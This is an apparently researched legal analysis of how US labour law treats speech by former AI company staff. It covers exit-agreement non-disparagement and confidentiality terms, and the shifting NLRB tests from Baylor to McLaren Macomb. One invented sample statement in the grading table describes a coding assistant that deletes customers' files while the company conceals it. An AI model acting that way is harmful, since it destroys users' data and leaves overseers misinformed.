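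NLRB prosecutors had argued that staff would have to walk past offensive imagery on their way to work. The argument was reasonable in principle, because the Board has protected employees who try to rid their workplace of offensive remarks, but it failed on the evidence. Only one colleague testified that she found the mural racist. She believed it would include a cherry blossom, which she associated with Japan's occupation of Korea, but the organisers had already agreed to replace the flower. Prosecutors also argued that unhappy clients might make life harder for staff, but the judge thought that effect was too indirect.

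A similar argument from an AI employee, that a disaster would lead to lawsuits, public anger and lost jobs at the company, would look weak after this decision. The decision also suggests that the text of a statement matters a great deal, so an employee who is worried about working conditions needs to mention them. All three participating Board members agreed on the result, including David Prouty, a Biden appointee, so the change of administration does not explain it.

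### The Gaza protest at Microsoft

The second case began in May 2024, when a group of Microsoft employees started a petition objecting on ethical grounds to the company's contracts to supply Azure, its cloud computing service, to the Israeli government. The petition also demanded that Microsoft ensure the safety of "Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees" by protecting their speech and fundraising on company platforms. Months later, two employees organised a protest on the Redmond campus with a walkout, a vigil, speakers and a fundraiser, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). Security staff repeatedly told them to move to nearby public property. They went ahead anyway, and Microsoft fired them.

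The NLRB's Seattle office asked the Division of Advice, a group of lawyers under the General Counsel, whether the firings were lawful. The Division replied on 10 July (NLRB, 2026, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*), and the press reported its answer at the end of August (Campbell, 2026, *NLRB Atty OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*). The lawyers concluded that the protest was meant to end Microsoft's ties with Israel, draw attention to conditions in Gaza and raise money for relief, none of which concerned working conditions. The invitation linked to a campaign toolkit, which linked to the petition containing the demand about staff safety, but the lawyers found that connection too indirect. They told the regional office to dismiss the charge unless the employee withdrew it.

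The employee had also argued that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, and through it profits and staff pay. The lawyers rejected this too. Almost any business decision affects profits, so if the argument worked, the limit in *Eastex* would exclude very little.

The memo advises a regional office and does not bind the Board. But it shows how the General Counsel is likely to treat similar charges, as OnLabor's *September 4, 2026* (2026) pointed out. McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* gives the view of Hugh Murray, a lawyer at the firm, that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a Board under another administration might decide differently.

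The Board took a broader view of protected activity in 2024. A Home Depot employee had refused to remove the letters "BLM", for "Black Lives Matter", from a work apron, and several others at the store wore the same letters. The NLRB announced in *Board Rules Employee's "Black Lives Matter" Action at Home Depot Was Protected* that the company had broken the law by discharging the employee. Under that decision, activity stays protected if improving working conditions is one of its objectives, even if other objectives are more important. An appeals court refused to enforce the order in 2025 on other grounds. The decision is still Board law, but the General Counsel intends to ask the Board to overturn it.

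Someone with mixed motives therefore has a real argument today, if working conditions are a genuine part of their message. The Microsoft memo quotes a federal appeals court's warning that employees cannot win protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one". A single line about staff morale at the end of an essay on human extinction would probably not qualify the essay for protection.

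Other rulings on political and social causes mostly depend on the same link. Proskauer's *When Protesting Is Not Protected* reports that the Board found that bar staff who joined Black Lives Matter demonstrations in their own time were acting together but were not protected by the Act. Law360's *Non-Work Political Advocacy Not Shielded By Labor Law* (2020) reported similar advice about a union employee who was also a state legislator and had testified for police reform. A later General Counsel took a broader view, according to Perkins Coie, and considered a doctor protected both when she spoke to medical students about racism in the profession and when she tweeted about being suspended for it. The doctor was at least talking about conditions in her own line of work. AI researchers could make a similar argument for speech about pressure to stay quiet inside their laboratories, but it would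 be harder to make for speech about a model's behaviour.

### Disloyalty and falsehood

Speech that meets both requirements can still lose protection because of how the employee expresses it. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), known as *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcaster involved. In 1949 the company's technicians in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in a dispute over whether an arbitrator should review dismissals. They picketed the station for weeks with signs about the dispute, and kept their jobs. Then some of them printed 5,000 handbills that asked whether the company considered Charlotte "a second-class city" and complained that its new television service showed only old films and no local sport. The handbills did not mention the union or the dispute. The company fired ten technicians.

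The Board ordered the company to reinstate one technician, who had nothing to do with the handbills, and the Supreme Court upheld the Board's refusal to reinstate the other nine. The nine had not knowingly misstated any facts, and their real purpose, a better contract, was lawful. But they had left that purpose out of the handbills and had written "as experts, in the interest of consumers and the public at large". The Court saw this as disloyalty, which is good cause for dismissal.

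This is awkward for AI safety staff, because most of them want to speak as experts in the public interest. Under the Board's current two-part test, an appeal to outsiders must indicate that it relates to a dispute between employees and their employer, and it must not be "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" that it loses protection. The appeal needs no special wording, but readers must be able to tell without guessing that working conditions are at stake. Judge Anzalone held that Hwang's email would also have failed this part of the test, but the Board did not rule on that point.

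How far *Jefferson Standard* applies to former employees is debatable. The Court relied largely on a provision that stops the Board from reinstating employees fired "for cause", and on the loyalty employees owe while the company is paying them. Neither fits a former employee well. But the Court added that even if the handbills had counted as concerted activity, the technicians' methods would have removed their protection. The Board also repeated the disloyalty limit in *McLaren Macomb*, a case about people who had lost their jobs (see the text in Open Casebook's *Protected Concerted Activity*). Former employees would therefore be unwise to assume that the limit no longer applies to them.

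Employees lose protection for statements they know to be false or make with reckless disregard for the truth, but not for honest mistakes. Predictions about future AI systems are hard to prove false, so the risk is mostly in factual claims, such as that a model failed a particular test. Attaching documents is also risky. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* described a case in which an employee's social media post about working conditions included a password-protected link to confidential business discussions. NLRB lawyers thought the link removed the protection the post would otherwise have had.

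### Five sample statements

The table applies these rules to five invented statements. In each case, the speaker was an ordinary engineer whose colleagues shared the concern, and the statement is true and reveals no confidential documents.

| Statement by a former AI employee | Likely to be protected? |
|---|---|
| "The company threatened to cancel our vested shares unless we signed a contract we couldn't discuss." | Yes |
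| "Managers told us to skip safety tests, and people who refused got bad reviews." | Probably |
| "Staff who review violent content all day are getting ill, and the company won't give them breaks." | Yes |
| "The next model could help someone start a pandemic, and the company will release it anyway." | Probably not |
| "The coding assistant deletes customers' files, and the company hasn't told them." | Almost certainly not |

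Equity is pay, and the Supreme Court remarked in *Eastex* that few topics concern employees as immediately as their wages. Current staff hold the same kind of shares and will receive the same contract when they leave, so a former employee's statement about equity is useful to them even if the speaker is mainly concerned with their own money. The speaker could point to this if the company argued that they had left and were pursuing a private quarrel over an investment.

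The two halves of the statement about skipped tests probably differ in whether they are protected. Which tests a model must pass before release is a product decision, and the company would cite *Lutheran Social Service* and the Microsoft memo to argue that such decisions belong to management. The engineer's best reply is that the statement is about what managers ordered staff to do and how they punished refusal. Performance reviews are clearly a working condition. The Board once protected a letter to a company's chairman about creating a new department, which is a management decision, because the letter also dealt with how staff terms would change. Without the part about bad reviews, the engineer would have to argue that skipping tests is itself a working condition for people whose job is testing. That might persuade a sympathetic Board, but probably not the present General Counsel.

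Labour law has traditionally covered danger to staff. In a case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity*, workers walked out of a machine shop because it lacked adequate heating, and the Supreme Court held that the Act protected them. Workers can also make such complaints publicly. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes a building contractor that fired five employees after several of them complained about hazardous conditions in a YouTube video. The case settled and the workers received full back pay. A company's strongest objections to the sample statement would be that it is exaggerated or that the engineer never reviewed violent content. Whether it is exaggerated is a question of evidence. The objection that the engineer never reviewed such content should fail if the engineer was supporting colleagues who did, because the Act protects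 employees who help one another.

The best argument for protecting the pandemic warning is that the danger affects employees too. A pandemic could kill them along with everyone else. The company is also asking them to build the model, and some of them may later face blame or legal trouble over it. If a factory worker can complain about a machine that might injure ten people in the building, it seems odd that an engineer cannot complain about a model that might kill millions, including the engineer's coworkers.

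The company has the better argument under current law. Everyone has an interest in avoiding a pandemic, so the engineer does not hold that interest as an employee. The Board would also notice that the engineer asks the company to change what it releases and does not ask for anything that would improve anyone's job. A statement about a specific danger to staff, such as handling biological samples while testing the model, would have a much stronger claim to protection, but it would be a different and much narrower warning.

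The statement about deleted files is close to the handbill in *Jefferson Standard*. It attacks the product, it could drive away customers, and it contains no sign of a labour dispute. The engineer could argue that support staff have to deal with the angry customers, but this resembles the argument about unhappy clients that failed in the mural case. The engineer could also argue that managers had blamed engineers for a fault they were not allowed to fix, which might work if it were in the statement. A former employee can add that they no longer owe the company loyalty, but that does not connect the statement to anyone's working conditions.

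### Challenging the promise instead of defending the statement

These grades matter much more when a company punishes someone for a particular statement than when someone challenges the exit agreement itself. Under *McLaren Macomb*, the test is whether the wording of the promise would deter protected speech, whatever the signer was planning to say. The NLRB (2026) similarly summarised its *Prime Communications* ruling as finding the severance terms unlawful because their breadth would deter employees from using their protected rights.

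Suppose a safety researcher who has promised never to criticise the company wants to publish a warning about a pandemic. The NLRA probably does not protect the warning. But the promise also forbids the researcher from saying that the company threatened people's shares, and the NLRA does protect that statement. The promise can therefore be unlawful even if the researcher does not want to discuss shares. A company might instead write a promise that covers only the technical safety of its models and clearly exempts pay and working conditions. That promise would silence the speech that matters most to the public, and it would be much harder to challenge under the NLRA.

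If the researcher wins, the Board's order will determine what they can say. If the order and notice are as broad as those the judge recommended in Meta's case, the researcher should be free in practice to discuss pandemics as well as pay, because the company would have to tell signers that it will not enforce the promise at all. The company's best counterargument is that the Board exists to protect Section 7 rights and should not release people to say things Section 7 does not cover. On that view, the promise is void only for protected speech.

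The broader reading, that the order voids the whole promise, seems better. If the order voided only part of it, each signer would have to guess which of their statements were protected, and even labour lawyers disagree about that. Many signers would stay silent about pay too, which is the harm the order is supposed to remedy. But a company could ask for a narrower order or settle on narrower terms, so the exact wording of the notice to signers is important. The company could also offer employees who leave later a rewritten promise that still covers its products.

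A broad order removes the promise not to criticise, but separate promises about confidential information may still be valid. The order also doesn't make the pandemic warning protected activity. If a company shut a former employee out of a share sale because of that warning, it might not commit an unfair labour practice, although it probably would if it did so because of a statement about equity. A former employee excluded over the warning would have to look to contract or state law instead.

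Delay is another problem, since the *Prime Communications* case took more than three years from charge to ruling. Carey has meanwhile asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb*, the decision such a case depends on. A researcher who publishes before the Board issues an order risks a lawsuit for breach of contract, and would have to persuade a court that the promise was unlawful from the start. The hospital's contract in *McLaren Macomb* required employees who broke it to pay damages and the hospital's legal fees.

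## The test for non-disparagement and confidentiality terms in exit agreements

The NLRB currently judges an exit agreement by its wording. Under its 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb*, a company breaks the law merely by offering an employee a term that would restrict Section 7 rights, unless the term is narrowly tailored. A narrowly tailored term restricts those rights no more than a legitimate purpose requires. As of early December 2026, the Board does not appear to have overruled the decision, but the General Counsel has asked it to, and since August it has had enough Republican members to do so.

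Two other tests could replace the *McLaren Macomb* test. The Board used a more permissive one from 2020 to 2023, set out in *Baylor* and *IGT*, which looked at how the company offered the agreement and gave little weight to its wording. The General Counsel has proposed another, under which only an explicit waiver of Section 7 rights can be unlawful. A lifelong promise not to criticise an AI company is almost certainly unlawful under *McLaren Macomb*, but would usually be lawful under either of the other tests.

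### Baylor and IGT

Baylor, which runs hospitals in Texas, fired Dora Camacho in September 2016 and offered her more than $10,000 to sign a separation agreement. She would have had to keep information about Baylor's operations, finances and staff secret, make no negative remarks about it, and not help anyone else with a claim against it unless the law compelled her. Camacho refused and filed a charge. Another 26 workers made similar agreements with Baylor.

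A judge found the non-assistance and secrecy terms unlawful, using the Board's test for workplace rules, which weighs a rule's effect on employees' rights against the employer's reasons for it. In the NLRB's *Baylor University Medical Center* (2020), the Board reversed the judge and upheld all three terms. It held that an exit agreement is not a workplace rule, and that a company may offer one if four conditions hold:

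1. Signing is voluntary.
2. The agreement deals only with what the person does after leaving.
3. It does not affect pay or benefits that the person has already earned.
4. The company does not offer it in coercive circumstances, for example to someone it fired for activity the Act protects.

None of these conditions depends on how much speech the agreement forbids. The Board had been stricter in *Clark Distribution Systems* (2001), where it held that it was unlawful to offer an agreement in which the employee promised not to help with claims against the company. A former employee who had made that promise later refused to help an NLRB agent with an investigation because he feared losing his severance pay and being sued by the company.

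In *Baylor*, the Board limited that holding to companies that had unlawfully fired the people who received the agreement. It reasoned that such a company has already shown it will retaliate, and that its former employees probably have evidence an investigator would want. Baylor had shown no such hostility, so the Board saw no reason to think Baylor's offer would discourage anyone from using their rights.

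Eight months later the Board applied the test again in *IGT d/b/a International Game Technology* (2020). IGT, a gaming machine company, offered laid-off staff two weeks' pay, extended health cover and help with finding work. In return they promised not to "disparage or discredit" the company, and they would lose the benefits if they made any public statement that harmed its business or reputation.

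Earlier in the same litigation, the Board had found that IGT unlawfully refused to bargain over subcontracting and threatened employees with a loss of overtime. Two of the three members still upheld the term, because those violations did not show that IGT had discriminated against anyone for using Section 7 rights. They added that employees do not read every company document with Section 7 in mind.

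Lauren McFerran dissented, arguing that paying someone to give up Section 7 rights is coercive in itself, however politely the company makes the offer. Employees who accept the money will tend to keep quiet to protect it, as the man in *Clark* did. She also relied on a 1940 Supreme Court ruling that individual employees cannot broadly sign away their rights under the Act.

The *Baylor* test favoured employers in practice. NLRB lawyers applied it to an employee fired shortly after asking how to contest a performance rating and complaining about a supervisor. The employee had accepted three weeks' pay in return for a release and promises to maintain confidentiality and not participate in claims. The lawyers concluded that the promises did not infringe Section 7 rights.

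Some AI companies' agreements might still have failed the condition about earned benefits. OpenAI's 2024 contract let people keep their vested equity in return for signing, which is hard to reconcile with a test that protects what people have already earned. OpenAI could reply that its equity documents had included this requirement from the start. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Neel Nanda a cash payment when he left in mid-2022, while *Baylor* was still the law, and the Board would probably have found that lawful.

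### The decision in McLaren Macomb

McLaren Macomb is a hospital in Mount Clemens, Michigan, with about 2,300 staff. About 350 of them had recently unionised when the pandemic began. In March 2020 government orders stopped routine procedures, and the hospital furloughed eleven of these employees, who mainly greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre. That summer it made the furloughs permanent without telling the union. It offered each of the eleven a severance agreement paying between $288 and $6,941, and all of them signed.

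The General Counsel challenged two of the agreement's terms. One barred signers from disclosing its contents to "any third person" except a spouse and legal or tax advisers, unless a court or agency compelled disclosure. The other barred them from making statements to the hospital's employees or the public that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital, its affiliates, or their officers, employees and agents.

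Judge Robert Ringler, who had also heard *Baylor*, applied the NLRB's new test and found both terms lawful. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), three Democratic members of the Board reversed him and overruled *Baylor* and *IGT*.

The majority argued mainly that Section 8(a)(1) does not depend on the employer's motive or on whether the coercion succeeded. They therefore thought *Baylor* had been wrong to look for hostility on the employer's part. A company's bad record can make a promise of silence more frightening, but the promise discourages speech even when the company's record is clean.

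For the same reason, an offer is enough. If only signed agreements counted, a company could offer every departing employee unlawful terms at no risk. The Board could step in only after someone had accepted the terms and come forward despite them. The majority added that the Act protects the public as well as the individual employee, because the Board cannot start cases on its own and relies on people to bring it information.

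The majority then noted that the non-disparagement term was not limited to the signer's old job, protected a long list of people besides the hospital, and never expired. It also did not confine "disparage" to the disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue statements that the Act leaves unprotected. In the majority's view, the term would discourage signers from raising almost any labour problem with former colleagues, the union, the press or a government agency, and even from saying that the agreement was unlawful.

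The majority objected to the confidentiality term mainly because someone who is forbidden to show the agreement to anyone will hesitate to report it to the NLRB and cannot advise a former colleague who has just received the same offer.

It is less clear how a company could write a lawful non-disparagement term. The majority declined to define "narrowly tailored" and noted only that the Board had previously approved releases in which people gave up their own employment claims up to the date of signing. Its criticisms suggest that a promise not to make maliciously false statements about the company might be lawful. The order also left alone a sentence in the same paragraph of the contract that forbade signers to reveal confidential or proprietary information. Goldich, Keith and Coss noted in *NLRB Rules Broad* that employers routinely use non-disparagement and confidentiality terms in exit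 agreements, so the decision put many standard contracts in doubt.

### Kaplan's dissent

Marvin Kaplan, who had voted with the majority in both *Baylor* and *IGT*, agreed that the hospital had broken the law but thought the Board could have reached that result without changing its test. The hospital had bypassed the union and dealt directly with the employees. Kaplan considered this coercive enough to make its offer unlawful even under *Baylor*, and the majority agreed on that point. He therefore regarded what the majority wrote about companies with clean records as dicta, remarks that are unnecessary to a decision and do not bind later cases.

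Kaplan also defended *Baylor* on its merits. He argued that employees can lose their jobs for breaking a workplace rule, whereas signing an exit agreement is voluntary and those who refuse lose nothing they already had. He added that if the company has never interfered with employees' rights, a departing employee has little reason to expect it to enforce the agreement against protected speech. He accused the majority of outlawing any term that someone could conceivably read as restricting Section 7 rights.

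The majority replied that exit agreements pressure people differently from workplace rules. An exit agreement offers money to someone who is losing a job, usually on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

Kaplan also pointed out that in all three earlier cases where the Board had struck down an exit agreement, the company had broken the law in some other way too. The majority answered that the Board had judged each agreement separately from the other violations. Both descriptions seem accurate, so the earlier cases do not settle which test is right.

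The majority has the stronger case on coercion. Kaplan's point about free choice works reasonably well for the signer, who gets paid, but not for the signer's former colleagues, who receive nothing and lose a source of information. The company's clean record also does little to reassure someone who will owe its legal fees if they guess wrong about what they may say. But Kaplan had reason to worry about breadth, since a company that read the decision carefully and wanted to comply would still not know how much criticism it could lawfully forbid.

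### The Sixth Circuit and the General Counsel's memos

The hospital took the case to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, a three-judge panel enforced the Board's order in full on 19 September 2024, but relied on the ground that Kaplan and the majority had shared. The hospital had ignored the union and dealt directly with the employees, who could reasonably infer that it meant to use the agreements against them. Its offer was therefore unlawful under *Baylor* and *IGT*, and the court did not decide whether the Board had been right to overrule those decisions.

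The judges hinted at some doubt about the test, writing that the hospital's arguments raised the question of whether a "text-alone approach" is consistent with the Act. They also noted that, after a Supreme Court ruling earlier that year, their court no longer defers to the NLRB's reading of the statute. An AI company that lost under *McLaren Macomb* could therefore ask an appeals court to reject the test, and the Sixth Circuit's ruling would not prevent this.

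Meanwhile, the General Counsel's office changed its position. In February 2025, William Cowen withdrew GC 23-05, the enforcement memo Jennifer Abruzzo had issued in March 2023. His memo, GC 25-05, also withdrew several others and cited a "backlog of cases", according to Perkins Coie. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a sign that exit terms were no longer a priority.

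These cases may not have been a priority, but regional offices kept bringing them. In September 2025, seven months after Cowen's memo, a regional office issued a complaint about the exit terms used by Valley Radiology, a medical practice in North Carolina.

### Prime Communications and Detrex

The Board applied *McLaren Macomb* to Prime Communications, the Texas phone retailer, in April 2026. By then two of the three members were Republicans. Spencer Smith, the former employee who brought the case, had promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, negative or other similar remarks" to any third party about the company or the people connected with it. The only exceptions were for remarks required by law or made in pending legal proceedings.

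Under the contract, this promise was "as broad as possible" and covered written information about the company "whether true or untrue". When Smith remarked that the ban on contacting staff seemed to cover even his friends at the company, a human resources officer told him he could speak to them as long as they did not discuss Prime. Smith was allowed to tell only his spouse, tax adviser or lawyer that the agreement existed.

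At least three other former employees had similar agreements. Two of them had promised not to "voluntarily assist any agency" or other third party in an action against the company's interests. If anyone asked them for information for such an action, they had to tell Prime. All three agreements entitled Prime to $5,000 for each breach, plus its legal fees. Before showing the agreement to their own lawyer, these employees had to warn the lawyer in writing that the lawyer was bound by it too.

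The judge, Eleanor Laws, found the non-disparagement and confidentiality terms unlawful and extended *McLaren Macomb*. That case concerned the offer of an agreement, but Laws held that a company also breaks the law by keeping an unlawful term in force, because the words are just as discouraging years later. None of Prime's agreements had an end date. Her holding could be important for former AI staff who signed lifelong promises years ago.

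All three Board members affirmed the judge's decision. According to a footnote in the NLRB decision, two of them, Chairman James Murphy and Scott Mayer, were open to reconsidering *McLaren Macomb* but lacked a third vote. The unanimous result is weaker support for the judge's reading of the terms than it appears, because the Board disregarded Prime's objection to the findings that its terms were too broad. Prime had given no arguments for the objection in its brief.

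Judges have continued to apply the test. According to Venable, a judge in a May 2026 case against Detrex Corporation rejected the company's position that *McLaren Macomb* should be overruled, and found that the company's confidentiality and non-disparagement terms were not narrowly tailored. A brief by NLRB lawyers describes another case, in which a judge found Honeywell International's separation agreement unlawful under *McLaren Macomb*. Judges have to follow Board precedent, so these rulings give little indication of what the Board itself will do.

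### The doctor's signing bonus

The case against Valley Radiology gives the Board a good opportunity to change the test. Leena Mammen, a radiologist, joined the practice with a $50,000 signing bonus. Her contract treated the bonus as a loan that the practice would forgive monthly over a year. She resigned in July 2023, before the year was over, and had ten days to repay the balance, a significant part of the bonus.

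The practice gave Mammen ten more days and offered to let her keep the rest of the bonus if she released it from any claims and agreed to two terms requiring her silence. She did not sign or reply. She kept the money and filed a charge.

The non-disparagement term would have barred her from disparaging or defaming the practice, or knowingly doing anything likely to harm it or its relationships with staff, clients or the public. She could respond truthfully to enforce the agreement, or when a subpoena or court order required her to give evidence in "a legal or administrative proceeding". The confidentiality term covered "the fact or contents" of the agreement, with exceptions for lawyers, financial advisers, tax authorities, a spouse or partner, unemployment claims, court orders and any disclosure "otherwise allowed under applicable law".

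Mammen left voluntarily, never signed, and did not accuse the practice of any other violation, so only the wording of the offer could make it unlawful. *Baylor* and *McLaren Macomb* differ on whether wording alone is enough. The practice admitted that both terms were unlawful under *McLaren Macomb* and asked the Board to return to *Baylor*. In March 2026 the judge, Robert Giannasi, found both terms unlawful, as precedent required, but did not order the practice to forgive the debt.

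The practice would probably win under *Baylor*. Mammen had not yet earned the unforgiven part of her bonus, so the offer took away nothing that was already hers. Vested equity is different because the employee has already done the work for it.

### The General Counsel's explicit-waiver test

In May 2026, General Counsel Crystal Carey's office asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* and adopt a new test (Bandini, *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*). Under that test, a term would be unlawful only if it explicitly waived Section 7 rights and the waiver was not narrowly tailored. The office neither defended the judge's decision nor supported the practice.

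A company could lawfully ask someone to give up their own existing claims under the Act, because that waiver, though explicit, is narrow. A promise not to help other employees with their NLRB cases, or not to file charges about future events, would be unlawful. A general promise not to disparage the company would be lawful, because it does not mention any Section 7 right.

Bandini's first argument was that exit agreements prevent lawsuits, and that the Board has favoured private settlements since its earliest days. Companies want protection from former staff who may be angry and no longer owe them loyalty. Departing staff often need severance pay to get by until their next job. She argued that if the Board strikes down standard terms, it may prevent deals that both sides want. This is plausible, but she cited no evidence that companies have offered less severance since 2023.

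She also argued that *McLaren Macomb* reads contracts differently from ordinary people. Someone who promises not to disparage a company will think of public attacks on its reputation and is unlikely to think of giving evidence to a labour agency. In a 1991 case the Board read a release of claims about an employee's "total employment" in this common-sense way. It held that the release did not cover claims from a future job with the same company, because nobody signing a release on departure would have had such claims in mind.

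Bandini's account of precedent is stronger for confidentiality terms than for non-disparagement terms. She wrote that before 2023 the Board had never struck down a promise to keep an agreement's contents secret, and the majority in *McLaren Macomb* had to overrule parts of two earlier decisions to do so. But in 2018 the Board struck down a general non-disparagement term in a case against the food distributor Shamrock Foods, and Bandini asked it to abandon that ruling too.

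Finally, she argued that former employees have Section 7 rights, but comparatively weak ones, because they would no longer benefit from better conditions at the old company. She made an exception for helping the NLRB with its investigations. Current staff may be too afraid of retaliation to talk, so former employees are often valuable witnesses.

This argument does not fit AI companies very well. Former employees who hold equity may depend on the company for years to let them sell it, so they still have a stake in how the company treats its shareholders. Current employees' interest in hearing from a colleague is also no weaker after that colleague leaves.

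Bandini applied her test and concluded that Valley Radiology had broken the law after all. She thought the general ban on disparagement was acceptable by itself but objected to its exception, which allowed Mammen to give evidence in an administrative proceeding only under a subpoena or court order. The exception implied that the ban covered what Mammen said to agencies, so she could not volunteer information to the NLRB about a colleague's case. That restriction amounted to an explicit waiver.

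The confidentiality term passed, although it would have kept Mammen from warning a colleague about the agreement's terms. Bandini did not think that naming tax authorities implied a ban on talking to every other agency. Even if it did, the term allowed disclosures permitted by law, which include giving information to the NLRB.

The test's treatment of the non-disparagement term gives companies an odd incentive to write vaguely. The practice could have made the term lawful by deleting the exception, which would have left Mammen with a promise that looked even broader. A person without a lawyer may well take a vague promise of silence to cover everything. Bandini added that a company still could not use a lawful term in an unlawful way, for example by suing someone for testifying to the NLRB. That would protect people who speak, but it would not help those who stay silent because they believe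 the contract forbids them to speak.

The proposal is still better for employees than *Baylor*, under which Bandini thought both of the practice's terms would be lawful. She saw little point in letting companies offer waivers that would be unlawful once signed, especially if the waiver discouraged the signer from reporting it. If the Board rejects her test, however, she would rather it return to *Baylor* than keep *McLaren Macomb*.

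The table below compares the results of applying the three tests to simplified wording. The results assume that the signer is an employee under the Act, the company has committed no other violation, and the company is offering new money.

| Promise | *Baylor* and *IGT* | *McLaren Macomb* | General Counsel's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will never make negative statements about the company." | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
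| "I will tell only my spouse, lawyer and accountant about this agreement." | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "I will not help anyone else with a claim against the company." | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| "I will not discuss pay or working conditions with current staff." | Uncertain | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| "I give up my own claims about my job up to today." | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

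How *Baylor* applies to the promise about pay is uncertain because Kaplan later wrote that the Board had never applied that test to a term that openly gave up Section 7 rights. Few companies would write such a term, and a departing AI researcher is much more likely to be asked to make the general promise not to criticise. The General Counsel's proposal would stop the researcher from challenging that general promise on the ground that it also covers protected subjects such as pay.

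### The Republican majority

The Board gained its third Republican, James Macy, in August 2026. President Trump had nominated Macy, a Department of Labor official, on 13 April, six days after the *Prime Communications* decision, according to Vedder's *Severance Agreement Scrutiny*. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported that the Senate's vote would let the Board begin reconsidering many Biden-era precedents. The members named on the NLRB's *Heather and Sabrina, LLC d/b/a Talking Headz* docket page are Murphy, Mayer, Macy and David Prouty, and one seat is empty. Prouty is the only Democrat and the only one of the four who took part in *McLaren Macomb*, where he voted with the majority.

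Carey's memo GC 26-04 sets out precedents she wants the Board to revisit, and one of its lists starts with exit terms, as Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reported. The memo refers to her office's brief in the Valley Radiology case.

In September the new majority overturned its first precedent, *Lion Elastomers*. That decision had given workers some leeway to lose their temper on picket lines and during other protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The reversal shows that the three Republicans will vote to overturn precedent, but it is weaker evidence of how they will treat exit agreements. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* explained that they relied on procedural findings, which leave their view of the underlying issue uncertain and may expose other precedents to challenge.

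*McLaren Macomb* might also be open to a procedural attack. Kaplan complained that the majority had decided a question it did not need to decide, and that the General Counsel had argued a different theory before the judge. A Board that wanted to overrule the decision without endorsing every part of *Baylor* could perhaps start with those objections.

Vedder predicted that the Board would overturn *McLaren Macomb* swiftly once it had a third Republican. About four months have passed without that happening, but it still seems likely. In the Valley Radiology case, both the company and the General Counsel want the decision overturned. The service list on the General Counsel's brief shows no lawyer for Mammen, so there may be nobody to defend the decision unless a union or another outside group joins the case. What would replace it is harder to predict, because Murphy and Mayer have said only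 that they are open to reconsidering it.

A new test would probably apply to pending cases, because the Board usually applies a change in the law to all of them unless that would cause "manifest injustice", as Judge Laws explained in *Prime Communications*. Someone who files a charge against an AI company today could therefore have a good case under *McLaren Macomb* and lose under its replacement. The employees who won before a judge in the Meta case face the same risk, since the Board has not yet ruled. Charges about non-assistance terms are safer, because these terms would also be unlawful under the General Counsel's proposal. A threat to take away equity already earned would be hard to defend even under *Baylor*.

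## What an employer may lawfully keep confidential

A former employee who gets out of a non-disparagement term has usually also promised to keep the company's business information secret. Most people make this promise when they are hired, and the exit agreement repeats it or attaches the original contract. Honeywell, an industrial conglomerate, attached its hiring contract to the severance agreement it offered Stephen Ferguson, a project manager in Ohio whom it laid off in July 2023. Ferguson turned the offer down, partly because he had read about *McLaren Macomb*, but the hiring contract still bound him for two years after he left.

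In *Honeywell International, Inc* (2026), Judge Christal Key therefore judged the exit agreement under *McLaren Macomb* and the hiring contract under the Board's test for workplace rules, which also covers standing confidentiality agreements.

### The test for workplace rules

The current test comes from *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628*, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decided 3–1 in 2023. NLRB lawyers must first show that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their Section 7 rights, whatever the company intended. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job for a living and is considering, for example, comparing salaries with a colleague. If that employee could reasonably think the rule forbids the conversation, the Board presumes the rule is unlawful, even if a harmless reading is also reasonable.

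The company can then defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that narrower wording would not protect that interest. An AI company plainly has such an interest in its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so the dispute will nearly always be about whether narrower wording would have protected them just as well.

*Stericycle* replaced *Boeing* (2017), the balancing test that the judge in *Baylor* had used. Under *Boeing*, the Board also sorted rules into three groups, which the Hawaii Employers Council (2023) lists as presumptively lawful, presumptively unlawful and open to case-by-case review. In the few years after *Boeing*, the Board approved rules on whole subjects, including non-disparagement and the secrecy of workplace investigations. McFerran and colleagues objected that the Board was approving such rules with almost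 no regard to their wording, and that *Boeing* never required employers to write narrowly. They thought employees who fear for their jobs will read an unclear rule cautiously and keep quiet. *Boeing* appealed to companies because they could copy a type of rule that the Board had already approved.

The two tests differ mainly on vague rules. An open ban on discussing wages is unlawful under either.

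### Business secrets and working conditions

Honeywell's contract defined confidential information at length, and Key did not object to most of the definition. She accepted that trade secrets, inventions, unpublished patents, customer lists, and business and marketing plans have nothing to do with employees' rights under the Act. By the same reasoning, an AI company can protect its model weights, source code, unreleased training methods, launch plans and customers' data.

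She objected to a few vague phrases, such as "knowledge, data, information" and "financial information, operating and cost data", because an employee would reasonably think they forbade discussing wages with a coworker or a union. She also objected to "the identities and competencies of Honeywell's employees", because an employee would think they could not give coworkers' names to a union organiser.

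A Honeywell human resources director testified that the company kept its employees' abilities secret so that competitors could not lure them away with higher salaries. AI companies share this worry, probably to a greater degree. But they would be keeping the secret partly to hold pay down, which is an awkward justification under a labour statute. Key held that Honeywell could have protected its products with a narrower term that left staff free to discuss their coworkers, wages and benefits.

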